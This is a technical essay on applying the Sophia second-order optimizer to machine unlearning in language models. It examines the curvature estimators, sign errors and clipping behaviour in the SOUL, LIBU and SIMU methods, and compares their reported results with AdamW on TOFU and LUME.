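3. Every $k$ steps, compute a fresh estimate $\hat h_t$ of the diagonal of the curvature matrix.
4. Average that too, $h_t = \beta_2 h_{t-k} + (1-\beta_2)\hat h_t$. Between refreshes, $h_t$ keeps its last value.
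5. Divide $m_t$ by $\gamma h_t$, or by a small constant $\varepsilon$ if that is larger.
6. Clip the result, so that values above 1 become 1 and values below −1 become −1.
7. Multiply by the learning rate $\eta_t$ and subtract from the weights.

With weight decay $\omega$, the whole update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\omega)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\ \varepsilon\}},\ 1\right).$$

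Both averages start at zero, and Sophia makes no correction for this, whereas AdamW does.

The constant $\gamma$ sets the threshold for clipping. On a quadratic loss with a diagonal Hessian and exact curvature, gradient divided by curvature is the distance to the minimum along each weight. Leaving momentum aside, Sophia moves a weight by the full learning rate $\eta$ when this distance exceeds $\gamma$, and by proportionally less when it is shorter. In the earlier example, the curvatures are 100 and 1 and the starting point is $(1, 10)$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, both distances exceed $\gamma$, so both weights move by $\eta$, as they would in AdamW's first step. When $a$ reaches 0.01, its gradient is 1, and dividing that by $\gamma$ times the curvature gives $1/(0.05\times100) = 0.2$, so $a$ moves by a fifth of the learning rate. Lowering $\gamma$ makes more weights take the maximum step without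 changing the size of that step. Liu and colleagues recommend tuning $\gamma$ on a small model until 10% to 50% of the weights are unclipped.

Where the curvature estimate is negative or close to zero, Sophia divides by $\varepsilon$, and the weight usually moves by the full learning rate. The direction still depends only on the sign of $m_t$, so Sophia avoids the reversal that occurs with an exact Newton step on a negated loss.

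### Two ways to estimate the curvature

Liu and colleagues offer two estimators for the third step. Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector $u$ of independent standard normal numbers and returns

$$\hat h = u \odot (Hu),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Entry $i$ equals $H_{ii}u_i^2$ plus terms of the form $H_{ij}u_iu_j$. The average of $u_i^2$ is 1 and the average of $u_iu_j$ is 0, so on average only the diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ remains. Software computes $Hu$ by taking the gradient of the inner product of $g$ and $u$.

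The estimate from a single draw is very noisy. For example, if $H$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and the draw is $u = (1, -3)$, the estimate is $(-1, -12)$, although the true diagonal is $(2, -1)$. However, the method works for any loss with second derivatives, including NPO.

The Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator takes advantage of the form of the next-token loss. It runs the model on a batch of $B$ inputs, samples a label $\hat y_b$ for each from the model's own output distribution, and computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss on those sampled labels. The estimate is

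$$\hat h = B\,\hat g \odot \hat g,$$

which can never be negative. On average it equals the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

A one-weight model shows why the labels must be sampled from the model. Its weight is the logit for answering "yes", and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss is $0.9\times0.1 = 0.09$ whichever answer is the label. The gradient is −0.1 if the label is "yes" and 0.9 if it is "no". With labels sampled from the model, the average squared gradient is $0.9\times0.01 + 0.1\times0.81 = 0.09$, which equals the curvature. If the dataset's label is always "yes", the squared gradient is 0.01, one ninth of the curvature. If unlearning then lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.1, the curvature is still 0.09, but the squared gradient on the dataset's label is 0.81, nine times the curvature.

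The factor $B$ is needed because software normally returns only the average gradient over a batch. With sampled labels, the examples' gradients are independent and each has an expected value of zero, so the square of the batch average is, in expectation, the average squared gradient divided by $B$. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the batch has 16 examples, that is $0.09/16 \approx 0.0056$, and multiplying by 16 restores 0.09. The correction fails with the dataset's labels. If all 16 are "yes", every gradient is −0.1, so the square of the average is 0.01, and multiplying by 16 gives 0.16 instead of 0.09.

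A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so if the loss is an average over tokens, $B$ should count tokens. A batch with one 40-token answer then has $B = 40$. The usage example for Sophia on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, includes the sequence length in $B$, and the annotated code in *Sophia Optimizer* also takes a token count. However, the Ecosyste.ms example multiplies the sequence length by the length of the data loader, which in PyTorch is normally the number of batches, not the number of examples in a batch, so the line is worth checking before reuse.

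In pretraining, Liu and colleagues limited the extra computation by updating the curvature estimate every ten steps on part of the batch. On a 770-million-parameter model, a step took an average of 3.42 seconds with the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator, against 3.25 for AdamW. That estimator also gave the lowest validation loss, 2.524, compared with 2.554 for Hutchinson's estimator and 2.613 for AdamW. Optax, a library of optimizers, nevertheless uses Hutchinson's by default, so "Sophia with default settings" does not fully specify a paper's method.

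### SOUL's algorithm and settings

At each step, SOUL's Algorithm 1 computes the gradient of the GradDiff or PO loss, estimates the curvature, and averages both. It then adds the clipped step to the weights for forget data (ascent mode) or subtracts it for retain data (descent mode). Jia and colleagues take the ascent mode from influence unlearning. PO has no negated term and needs only the descent mode, so SOUL with PO is Sophia applied to the PO loss.

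The settings differ from those that Liu and colleagues used in pretraining:

| Setting | Liu and colleagues, pretraining | Jia and colleagues, unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1$, for the gradient | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| $\beta_2$, for the curvature | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.05 (Gauss-Newton-Bartlett) or 0.01 (Hutchinson) | 0.04 |
| $\varepsilon$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Clipping limit | 1 | 1 |
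| Batch size | 480 or 2,048 | 1 |
| Curvature refresh | Every 10 steps | Every step |

On TOFU, SOUL's retain weight $\lambda$ was 2 with GradDiff, 5 with PO and 1 with NPO. The PO and NPO runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twice that of GradDiff.

Jia and colleagues describe refreshing the curvature estimate at every step as consistent with Sophia, but the original refreshes it every ten steps. Batch size and $\beta_2$ affect the quality of the estimate more than the refresh interval does. A running average reflects roughly the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ estimates. SOUL's average is much noisier because it covers about 20 estimates with a batch size of 1, while the GPT-2 pretraining runs average about 100 estimates from 240 text sequences each, or 24,000 sequences in total.

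Jia and colleagues write that the curvature estimate is the element-wise square of the gradient. Computing it therefore takes almost no extra time or memory. On TOFU, GradDiff took 30 minutes under both AdamW and SOUL, while PO took 30 minutes under AdamW and 31 under SOUL, and NPO took 32 and 35, respectively. Memory use differed by less than 0.1% between the two optimizers.

Judging by the running times, the code probably squares the gradient it has already computed for the update, which depends on the dataset's labels. Sampled labels need an extra forward and backward pass, and doing that at every step should have added far more than three minutes. Refreshing a sampled-label estimate less often would also fit the running times, but it would not match the paper's description.

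Jia and colleagues released their code in the OPTML-Group/SOUL repository. The README does not specify which loss the code squares, where the labels come from or whether the code multiplies by $B$. Confirming these details would require checking the source files in the optimizer and unlearning folders, so any account of SOUL's curvature estimate based on the paper alone is provisional.

### Applying the minus sign once

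Anyone implementing Algorithm 1 first has to fix its sign. The GradDiff loss already contains the negative of the forget-set training loss. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary training loss on forget and retain examples. The gradient of the GradDiff loss is then

$$g = -g_f + \lambda g_r.$$

Subtracting a step along $g$ raises the forget-set loss, as intended. Algorithm 1 as printed computes the same gradient but adds the step in ascent mode. The two sign changes cancel, and the model trains on the forget set again. SOUL's forget-set accuracy on TOFU fell sharply, so the experiments can't have used the rule as printed.

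An alternative is to leave the loss positive, compute $g_f$ and $g_r$ on alternating batches, and switch between adding and subtracting the update. This gives the current gradient the correct sign, but the running average $m_t$ would then mix gradients that should push in opposite directions.

Suppose one weight always has $g_f = 1$ and $g_r = 3$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and no division or clipping. The intended movement over one forget batch and one retain batch is $+1 - 3 = -2$ (in units of the learning rate). But $m_t$ settles at about 1.95 after each forget batch and 2.05 after each retain batch. Adding the forget value and subtracting the retain value moves the weight by only −0.11, about a nineteenth of the intended distance. If clipping applies to both steps, they cancel exactly.

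The simplest fix is to negate forget-set gradients before averaging them and always subtract the step. In the example, the averages then settle at 0.89 and 1.11, and the weight moves by −2. Computing the whole GradDiff loss on a forget batch and a retain batch together has the same effect. A quick test is to turn off the retain term, run a few steps, and confirm that the ordinary training loss on the forget set rises.

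### The squared gradient of a difference

The squared gradient is also a questionable curvature estimate for GradDiff. Write $h_f$ and $h_r$ for the curvature of the training loss on the forget and retain sets along one weight. The curvature of the GradDiff loss is $-h_f + \lambda h_r$, while the squared gradient is

$$g^2 = g_f^2 - 2\lambda g_f g_r + \lambda^2 g_r^2.$$

The square is never negative, but it weights the retain part by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, and its middle term depends on whether the two gradients have the same sign.

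When $\lambda = 2$, $g_f = 2$ and $g_r = 1$, the combined gradient and the curvature estimate are both zero. If $g_r$ is −1 instead, the estimate is 16, although $g_f^2$ and $g_r^2$ are 4 and 1 in both cases. The estimate is smallest when the gradients cancel, at the weights where forgetting and retaining conflict most evenly. A reliable measure of retain curvature would be especially valuable there.

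PO avoids the subtraction, since both of its terms are ordinary training losses. But adding them before squaring the gradient still produces a cross term, and the labels still come from the dataset. The derivation of the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator covers only negative log-likelihood losses, so it doesn't apply to NPO. Sampling labels from the model would give the curvature of its output distribution rather than of the NPO loss, though that can still be a sensible preconditioner.

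For unlearning, the best-motivated choice is to divide the combined gradient by a sampled-label estimate computed from retain examples alone. This penalizes steps that would change retain behaviour, for the reason McKinney and colleagues give. Another option is to compute separate estimates for the forget and retain sets and divide by $h_f + \lambda h_r$, which also slows updates to weights that strongly affect the forget-set outputs. Both options need extra passes through the model at each refresh, but the added computation should be modest if the refresh happens every ten steps.

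### An influence step followed by Sophia

Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined the one-shot and iterative approaches in a system called LIBU. They built it for an unlearning competition whose organizers had fine-tuned OLMo to memorize invented stories, invented biographies with personal data, and real documents from its pretraining data. Teams had one hour of computing time per run, and the model had to keep an MMLU accuracy of at least 0.371.

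LIBU freezes the model and trains only LoRA adapters. Its first phase averages squared gradients over retain batches to get a value $F_i$ for each adapter weight, then moves the weight in proportion to

$$\frac{g_{f,i}}{F_i + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 10^{-3}.$$

The second phase runs Sophia on the forget set. It again estimates curvature from squared gradients and refreshes the estimate at random steps. This phase uses a $\gamma$ between 1.1 and 1.2, about thirty times SOUL's value.

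Kudelya and Shirnin write the first-phase step with a minus sign. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss, that step makes the model better at recalling the forget set, so an implementation needs a plus sign or a negated loss.

As in Fisher Removal, the damping $\kappa$ may be larger than the retain curvature, but Kudelya and Shirnin report no values of $F_i$. If the adapters have ten million weights and a typical retain gradient has length 1, the gradient's average squared entry is $10^{-7}$, ten thousand times smaller than $\kappa$. The divisor would then be about $10^{-3}$ for nearly every weight, and the phase would amount to gradient ascent with a learning rate 1,000 times larger.

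Kudelya and Shirnin compared three configurations with four baselines. The task score combines forgetting and retention, and the privacy score comes from an attack designed to recognize training examples. Higher is better for every score.

| Method | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBU, aggressive | 0.118 | 0.0 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| LIBU, balanced | 0.182 | 0.0 | 0.482 | 0.221 |
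| LIBU, conservative | 0.280 | 0.0 | 0.483 | 0.254 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| KL minimization | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |

The conservative version has the best task and MMLU scores. Gradient ascent and KL minimization have higher averages, but only because of their privacy scores, and their MMLU accuracy is close to random guessing. LIBU's privacy score of 0.0 is a serious weakness, since every baseline did better. (The paper's introduction gives the system's MMLU accuracy as 0.469, which matches none of the three configurations.)

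Smaller total weight movement could explain much of the difference between the LIBU configurations. For the conservative version, Kudelya and Shirnin halved the aggressive version's learning rate, cut the number of epochs from six to four, and doubled the effective batch size from 16 to 32. The last two changes leave a third as many updates. Because Sophia clips every step, the maximum distance a weight can move in the second phase fell to about a sixth of what it was in the aggressive version. They also raised the first-phase damping from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. They left testing the components separately to future work and did not run the second phase with AdamW, so we can't tell from these results what Sophia's curvature estimate added.

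### Restricting Sophia to selected neurons

Limiting which weights can change is another way to protect the rest of the model. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) first look for neurons that matter for recalling the forget set, then run GradDiff under Sophia with most other weights frozen.

To score a neuron, they scale its activation from zero up to its normal value $a$ in $n$ equal steps. At each step they take the derivative of the forget-set loss $\ell$ with respect to the activation:

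$$\mathrm{Att} = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\bigg|_{ja/n},$$

summed over all forget examples. A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score in its layer.

The sum approximates the loss with the neuron active minus the loss with it silenced. A neuron that helps the model recall the answer lowers the loss, so its score should be negative. The printed rule would therefore select neurons that hinder recall. Replacing the loss with the log-probability of the answer corrects this.

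In SIMU's second stage, only the attention projections and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers can change. Within the feed-forward matrices, a mask confines changes to the critical neurons and freezes the two running averages for the rest. The mask doesn't alter the Sophia rule for the weights that can change. Like SOUL, SIMU uses the squared gradient of the loss as its curvature estimate.

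Agarwal and colleagues tested SIMU on TOFU and on LUME, the benchmark from the competition that LIBU was submitted to. The overall score averages the forgetting, retention and privacy scores.

| Benchmark and model | Critical neurons | Overall score, SOUL | Overall score, SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 722 of 131,072 | 0.7957 | 0.7963 |
| TOFU, OLMo-1B | 29,554 of 32,768 | 0.8235 | 0.8438 |
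| LUME, Llama-2-7B | 1,870 of 131,072 | 0.607 | 0.659 |
| LUME, OLMo-1B | 23,089 of 32,768 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, the overall scores were almost equal, but SIMU traded weaker forgetting for better retention. Retain accuracy rose from 72.25% to 78.00%, and forget accuracy rose from 10.25% to 20%. On LUME, SIMU improved both retention and forgetting for the same model. The share of retain text the model could still reproduce rose from 0.771 to 0.830, while the share of forget text fell from 0.019 to 0.003.

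In the TOFU comparison on Llama-2-7B, SOUL and SIMU may have been trained with different batch sizes. The SOUL figures are identical to those published by Jia and colleagues, who used a batch size of 1, but Agarwal and colleagues list a batch size of 16 for all their runs. If Agarwal and colleagues took the SOUL figures from the earlier paper, SOUL made about 2,000 updates and SIMU about 125. At the same learning rate, fewer updates would by themselves tend to produce less forgetting and better retention, which is the pattern SIMU showed.

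The mask can't fully explain the gains, because with OLMo-1B on TOFU it lets 90% of the feed-forward neurons change, yet the overall score still rises by 0.02. Freezing the other weight matrices could account for some of that increase. In a separate test with OLMo-1B on LUME, stricter thresholds generally improved retention, which suggests that changing fewer weights helps. Excluding neurons that also matter for the retain set made the results slightly worse. Agarwal and colleagues didn't try the same mask with AdamW, so it is unclear whether the benefit depends on Sophia.

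## Checking whether the curvature estimate affects the step

Sophia's curvature estimate does not affect how far a weight moves when clipping overrides it or the constant $\varepsilon$ replaces it. An unlearning run can therefore use a second-order optimizer and still take steps that depend only on gradients. The published settings give a rough idea of when this happens, and logging a few values can show whether it happens in a particular run.

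### Three cases for each weight

Leaving weight decay aside, Sophia changes a weight by $-\eta\,\mathrm{clip}(m/\max\{\gamma h, \varepsilon\},\,1)$, where $m$ is the averaged gradient and $h$ the averaged curvature estimate. There are three possible outcomes:

| Case | Condition | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | $\lvert m\rvert \ge \max\{\gamma h, \varepsilon\}$ | $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$ |
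| Floor | $\gamma h \le \varepsilon$ and $\lvert m\rvert < \varepsilon$ | $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\,m$ |
| Curvature | $\gamma h > \varepsilon$ and $\lvert m\rvert < \gamma h$ | $-\eta\, m/(\gamma h)$ |

At the floor, Sophia is gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. The estimate $h$ appears in the formula for the step only in the curvature case. If $h$ rises by 10%, the step for a weight in that case shrinks by about 9%, while the step for a weight well inside either of the other cases doesn't change.

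### The thresholds under SOUL's settings

SOUL uses $\gamma = 0.04$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for GradDiff on TOFU. The thresholds below are calculated from these settings rather than measured in SOUL runs. They assume that $h$ is the average squared gradient, as the paper describes, with no batch factor.

Take first a weight whose gradient $g$ is the same at every step. Then $m = g$ and $h = g^2$, and above the floor the ratio that Sophia clips has size

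$$\frac{|g|}{0.04\,g^2} = \frac{25}{|g|}.$$

Sophia clips this weight's update when $|g|$ is between $10^{-5}$ and 25, a range of more than six orders of magnitude, so the weight moves by exactly $\eta$ per step. Above 25, the update is not clipped. Below $10^{-5}$, the update's denominator is at its floor $\varepsilon$, and the learning rate is $\eta/\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Next take a weight whose gradient is pure noise, with mean zero and root-mean-square size $s$. The squared gradient still averages $s^2$, but positive and negative gradients partly cancel in $m$, so its typical size is

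$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = s\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23\,s.$$

The ratio is now about $0.23s/(0.04s^2) \approx 5.7/s$, so curvature sets the typical step only if $s$ exceeds about 5.7. At lower values of $s$, the noise sometimes cancels almost completely and $m$ falls below the threshold. If the noise is Gaussian, this happens in about 1.4% of steps for a weight with $s = 0.1$.

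Gradients of these sizes are implausible for most weights in a large model. If all 7 billion weights had noisy gradients of size 5.7, the norm of the whole gradient would be about 480,000. In their pretraining runs, Liu and colleagues scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1.

The number of affected weights can also be bounded without assuming that they all have similar gradients. Curvature matters for a weight only if $\gamma h$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, which requires $h$ to be above $2.5\times10^{-4}$. The values of $h$ over all weights add up to at most $R^2$, where $R$ is the largest gradient norm in the run so far, so at most $4{,}000R^2$ weights can have a large enough $h$. If $R$ is 1, that is 4,000 weights out of 7 billion.

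### How the batch factor changes the result

If SOUL's code multiplies the squared gradient by the batch factor $B$, every value of $h$ is $B$ times larger. Curvature then starts to affect the step at $|g| = 25/B$ for a steady gradient and at about $s = 5.7/B$ for a noisy one. With one 40-token answer per batch and $B = 40$, these thresholds fall to 0.63 and 0.14.

The upper limit on the number of affected weights becomes $4{,}000BR^2$. The table gives this limit as a share of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. The last column uses 512 tokens, the maximum length of the text chunks in Jia and colleagues' Harry Potter experiments.

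| Largest gradient norm | $B=1$ | $B=40$ | $B=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 23% | No limit |

The true shares must be lower, because curvature affects a weight's step only if the weight's averaged gradient is also smaller than $\gamma h$. If SOUL's code omits the batch factor $B$, curvature can have had almost no direct effect on its steps unless the gradients were extremely large. If it includes $B$ as a token count and gradient norms were near 100, curvature could have affected a substantial minority of the weights. Whether SOUL was effectively a second-order method therefore depends on whether its code includes $B$ and how large its gradients were.

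Batch size affects clipping even when the code calculates $B$ correctly. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise in $m$ but leaves the expected value of $h$ unchanged, so the same $\gamma$ clips far more weights in a small batch. Suppose the gradient from a single token is pure noise of size $\sigma$, independent across tokens. In a batch of one 40-token answer, SOUL's settings leave the typical step unclipped when $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.9. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 on batches of 480 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, using $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\beta_1 = 0.96$. Their threshold is about 0.004, roughly 220 times lower. To match that threshold with one short answer per batch, SOUL would need a $\gamma$ of about 9 instead of 0.04, or about 360 if the code leaves out $B$.

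The tuning rule in the Sophia paper, which adjusts $\gamma$ until 10% to 50% of the weights are unclipped, is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. Even when a run follows the rule, the other 50% to 90% of its weights are updated using only the sign of the averaged gradient.

The rule is also less reliable when $\varepsilon$ is large, because it counts every weight with a ratio below 1 as unclipped, including those at the floor. Liu and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, which leaves few weights at the floor. With SOUL's $10^{-5}$, a run could have 30% of its weights unclipped and appear to be in the recommended range, even if all of those weights were at the floor and the curvature estimate had no effect on their steps.

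### Step lengths under Sophia and AdamW

Clipped Sophia moves every weight by $\eta$, so the same learning rate gives different step sizes than it does under AdamW. AdamW divides the averaged gradient by the root-mean-square gradient, so a weight with a noisy gradient moves by about $0.23s/s = 0.23$ times the learning rate. The table compares the two optimizers' steps, in units of $\eta$, for weights with noisy gradients, using SOUL's settings and no batch factor.

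| Gradient size $s$ | Typical Sophia step | Case | Typical AdamW step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | Floor | 0.23 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23 | Floor | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 1 | Clipped | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | Clipped | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.57 | Curvature | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.06 | Curvature | 0.23 |

In the clipped range, a weight with a noisy gradient moves about 4.4 times as far per step under Sophia as under AdamW. A weight with a steady gradient moves equally far under both, so no single change to AdamW's learning rate can match Sophia's steps on both kinds of weight.

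The noisy steps partly cancel over a run. With independent Gaussian gradients, the typical net movement after $T$ steps is about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ under AdamW and $3.6\,\eta\sqrt{T}$ under fully clipped Sophia. Over 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, that is about 0.0002 for AdamW and 0.0008 for Sophia.

The top row of the table shows an opposite effect. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) gives AdamW's default $\varepsilon$ as $10^{-8}$. AdamW therefore moves a weight with a gradient of $10^{-6}$ almost as far as any other noisy weight, whereas Sophia with SOUL's larger $\varepsilon$ barely moves it. Sophia's smaller steps on such weights could help protect parts of the model that have little to do with the forget set, and they require no curvature information. The larger $\varepsilon$ also makes Sophia, unlike AdamW, sensitive to the scale of the loss.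 Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes the steps of weights at the floor up to 1,000 times longer.

Jia and colleagues chose learning rates by grid search, so AdamW and Sophia sometimes used different rates. For GradDiff on the Harry Potter task with Llama-2-7B, both used $5\times10^{-6}$, and clipped noisy weights moved about 4.4 times as far per step under Sophia as under AdamW. For NPO on TOFU, AdamW used $2\times10^{-5}$ and Sophia used $10^{-5}$, but such weights still moved about 2.2 times as far per step under Sophia.

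Liu and colleagues' advice on learning rates fits this arithmetic. They recommend setting Sophia's rate to 0.8 times the best rate for AdamW, or 3 to 5 times the best rate for Lion, an optimizer that always moves each weight by the sign of an averaged gradient. Together these imply a Lion rate between 0.16 and 0.27 times AdamW's, a range that includes the 0.23 in the table. But the advice is for users who have already followed the tuning rule for $\gamma$. When Sophia clips nearly every coordinate, it behaves much like Lion, so 0.8 times AdamW's rate is probably too high for a fair comparison.

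### Clipping and curvature in Sophia's own ablations

Liu and colleagues tested Sophia's clipping and curvature estimate separately in pretraining, choosing learning rates by grid search. Clipping the averaged gradient without dividing by curvature gave a lower loss than AdamW. This is essentially a sign-based method. Adding the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimate lowered the loss much further. Dividing by curvature without clipping made training unstable, and it diverged when they refreshed the estimate only every five steps.

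In a second test, they kept the clipping and changed the curvature estimate. The Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimate did better than the empirical Fisher, which SOUL appears to use. Neither test directly compares the empirical Fisher with clipping alone, the comparison most relevant to SOUL.

A third test varied how often Sophia refreshes its curvature estimate. On a 30-million-parameter model, refreshing every 100 steps gave worse results than refreshing every 10, but still beat AdamW. Either the curvature changed slowly enough for old estimates to remain useful, or clipping provided much of the benefit.

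The main pretraining results suggest that curvature contributes to Sophia's gains. On the 355-million-parameter model, the validation loss was 2.691 with AdamW, 2.678 with Lion and 2.627 with Sophia. Switching to sign-based steps, as Lion does, therefore accounted for about a fifth of Sophia's improvement over AdamW. On the 125-million-parameter model, Lion did slightly worse than AdamW (2.924 against 2.921), while Sophia reached 2.875.

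These experiments are the best case for Sophia's curvature estimate, because the batches were large and Liu and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ for the purpose. The results also depend on how well the baselines were tuned. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) points out that people who propose an optimizer know it better than its competitors and may tune it more successfully.

### Independent tests in pretraining

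Later benchmarks did not reproduce Sophia's twofold speedup. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative, because three of its four authors also worked on the original Sophia paper. It compares AdamW with ten other optimizers on Llama-style models, tuning one hyperparameter at a time and repeating the cycle until the loss stopped improving. Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

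They explain that the original experiments did tune AdamW's learning rate, but the code did not fully shuffle the training data. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower on this partly ordered data than on properly shuffled data, which made the baseline weak. When Wen and colleagues raised only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, AdamW became up to twice as fast, as large a gain as the one originally claimed for Sophia.

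The Sophia version they describe uses Hutchinson's estimator, which was the weaker of the two estimators in the original Sophia paper, so the result is less conclusive for the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett version.

Wen and colleagues also found that similar optimizers can need different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. When each optimizer was tuned separately, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, so sign-based steps alone can be nearly as good as AdamW's in pretraining. The fastest optimizers multiplied the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

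Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about Sophia from about 2,900 training runs. On a 124-million-parameter model with batches of 16,000 tokens, Sophia diverged when they extended training, even at lower learning rates. With batches of 131,000 tokens, it diverged shortly after 130,000 steps. In the short runs at that batch size, the sign-based methods Lion and Signum beat AdamW, but Sophia did not. On a 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens, Sophia could beat AdamW over 8,000 steps but fell well behind in longer runs.

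Like the sign-based methods Lion and Signum, Sophia diverged at a learning rate of 0.002 and benefited from a longer warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. One would expect this if Sophia clipped most of its steps, but the evidence is indirect because noisy curvature estimates could also make training unstable.

The benchmarks make it less likely that Sophia's curvature estimate helps in unlearning, but they can't rule it out. Pretraining starts from random weights and lowers one loss over tens of thousands of steps, whereas unlearning starts from a trained model, often raises part of its loss, and runs for a few thousand steps at most. Late divergence is less of a concern in such short runs. Small batches are a greater concern because Semenov and colleagues expect sign-based methods to do poorly when gradients are noisy, and a batch with one 40-token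 answer is about 400 times smaller than the smallest they used.

### What to log during a run

An implementer can check which case applies by recording the following quantities after Sophia updates $m$ and $h$ but before it changes the weights.

1. The clipped share is the fraction of trainable weights with $\lvert m\rvert \ge \max\{\gamma h, \varepsilon\}$.
2. The floor share is the fraction with $\gamma h \le \varepsilon$ and $\lvert m\rvert < \varepsilon$. Subtracting both shares from 1 gives the fraction of weights whose step length depends on curvature.
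3. The distance moved is $\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert$, the length of the total change since the start of the run. The length of each individual step is useful too.

The shares should use the same $h$ that the optimizer divides by, including any batch factor. They are best reported for each layer, because a few layers with large gradients can behave differently from the rest. A short answer contains only a few of the vocabulary's tokens, so most rows of the input embeddings have averaged gradients at or near zero. These rows inflate the floor share even though they hardly move, so the log should count weights with $m = 0$ separately.

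In a run of 2,000 steps, logging every 20 steps or so is enough, with extra measurements near the start. A single measurement is misleading because the shares can change as forgetting proceeds. A model that fits the forget set well has small gradients on it at first, and they grow as gradient ascent lowers the probability of the original answers. Weights can therefore begin at the floor and become clipped later.

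A simple test of the code is to calculate the next step twice, once with the current $h$ and once with every $h$ raised by 10%, and apply only the first. If the two steps are almost identical, curvature has almost no direct influence at that point. The test also works when the code places $B$ or $\varepsilon$ differently from the published formula.

The length of each step is a second check. If Sophia clips all $N$ trainable weights, the step has length $\eta\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.42 for 7 billion weights at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. If the logged length, excluding weight decay, is close to this value, nearly every weight is moving by the full learning rate. Measuring AdamW's steps in the same way shows how much the two optimizers' step lengths differ at the chosen learning rates, and a controlled comparison can then match the total distance.

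The distance should be measured from the stored weights, not by summing the intended steps, because rounding can erase small updates. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding $5\times10^{-6}$ to such a weight leaves it unchanged if the code keeps no higher-precision copy. In such a run, at that learning rate, a full Sophia step changes only weights smaller than about 0.002, and a typical noisy AdamW step, at 0.23 times the length, changes only those below about 0.0005. Part of Sophia's apparent advantage could then come from its longer steps surviving rounding.

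## Reading the reported gains over AdamW

SOUL, which Jia and colleagues published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024, introduced the claim that a second-order optimizer unlearns better than AdamW. It compared the two optimizers on three tasks, using up to three forgetting losses on each. The paper reports final scores and settings but not what share of the updates was clipped or how far the weights moved, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether curvature produced the gains.

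### SOUL's results on TOFU

The main experiment uses the same Llama-2-7B chat model and 400-question forget set as the comparison with influence unlearning. Every run lasts five epochs with a batch size of 1. All four columns show accuracy.

| Loss and optimizer | Forget set | Retain set | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 85.75% | 89.00% | 86.32% |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% | 71.00% | 79.49% |
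| GradDiff, Sophia | 10.25% | 72.25% | 78.00% | 82.05% |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 84.62% |
| PO, Sophia | 28.75% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 86.32% |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% | 85.00% | 82.91% |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 81.25% | 89.00% | 85.47% |

On TOFU, switching to Sophia with GradDiff lowered forget accuracy by 62.5 points and retain accuracy by 4.25. With PO, forget accuracy fell by 8.25 points and retain accuracy stayed the same. With NPO, forget accuracy did not change. Most of the gain therefore comes from GradDiff. It is the only one of the three losses without a lower bound, and its outcome depends the most on how far the weights move.

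The NPO tie does not show that the optimizers are equally good, because both runs probably scored at chance level. An answer counts as correct if it is closer in meaning to the right answer than to any of the wrong ones. If Jia and colleagues used all five of TOFU's wrong answers, output unrelated to the question would be marked correct about one time in six, or 16.7%, which is close to the reported 16%. In their printed examples, both NPO models respond to forget-set questions with such output, in the form of repeated meaningless characters.

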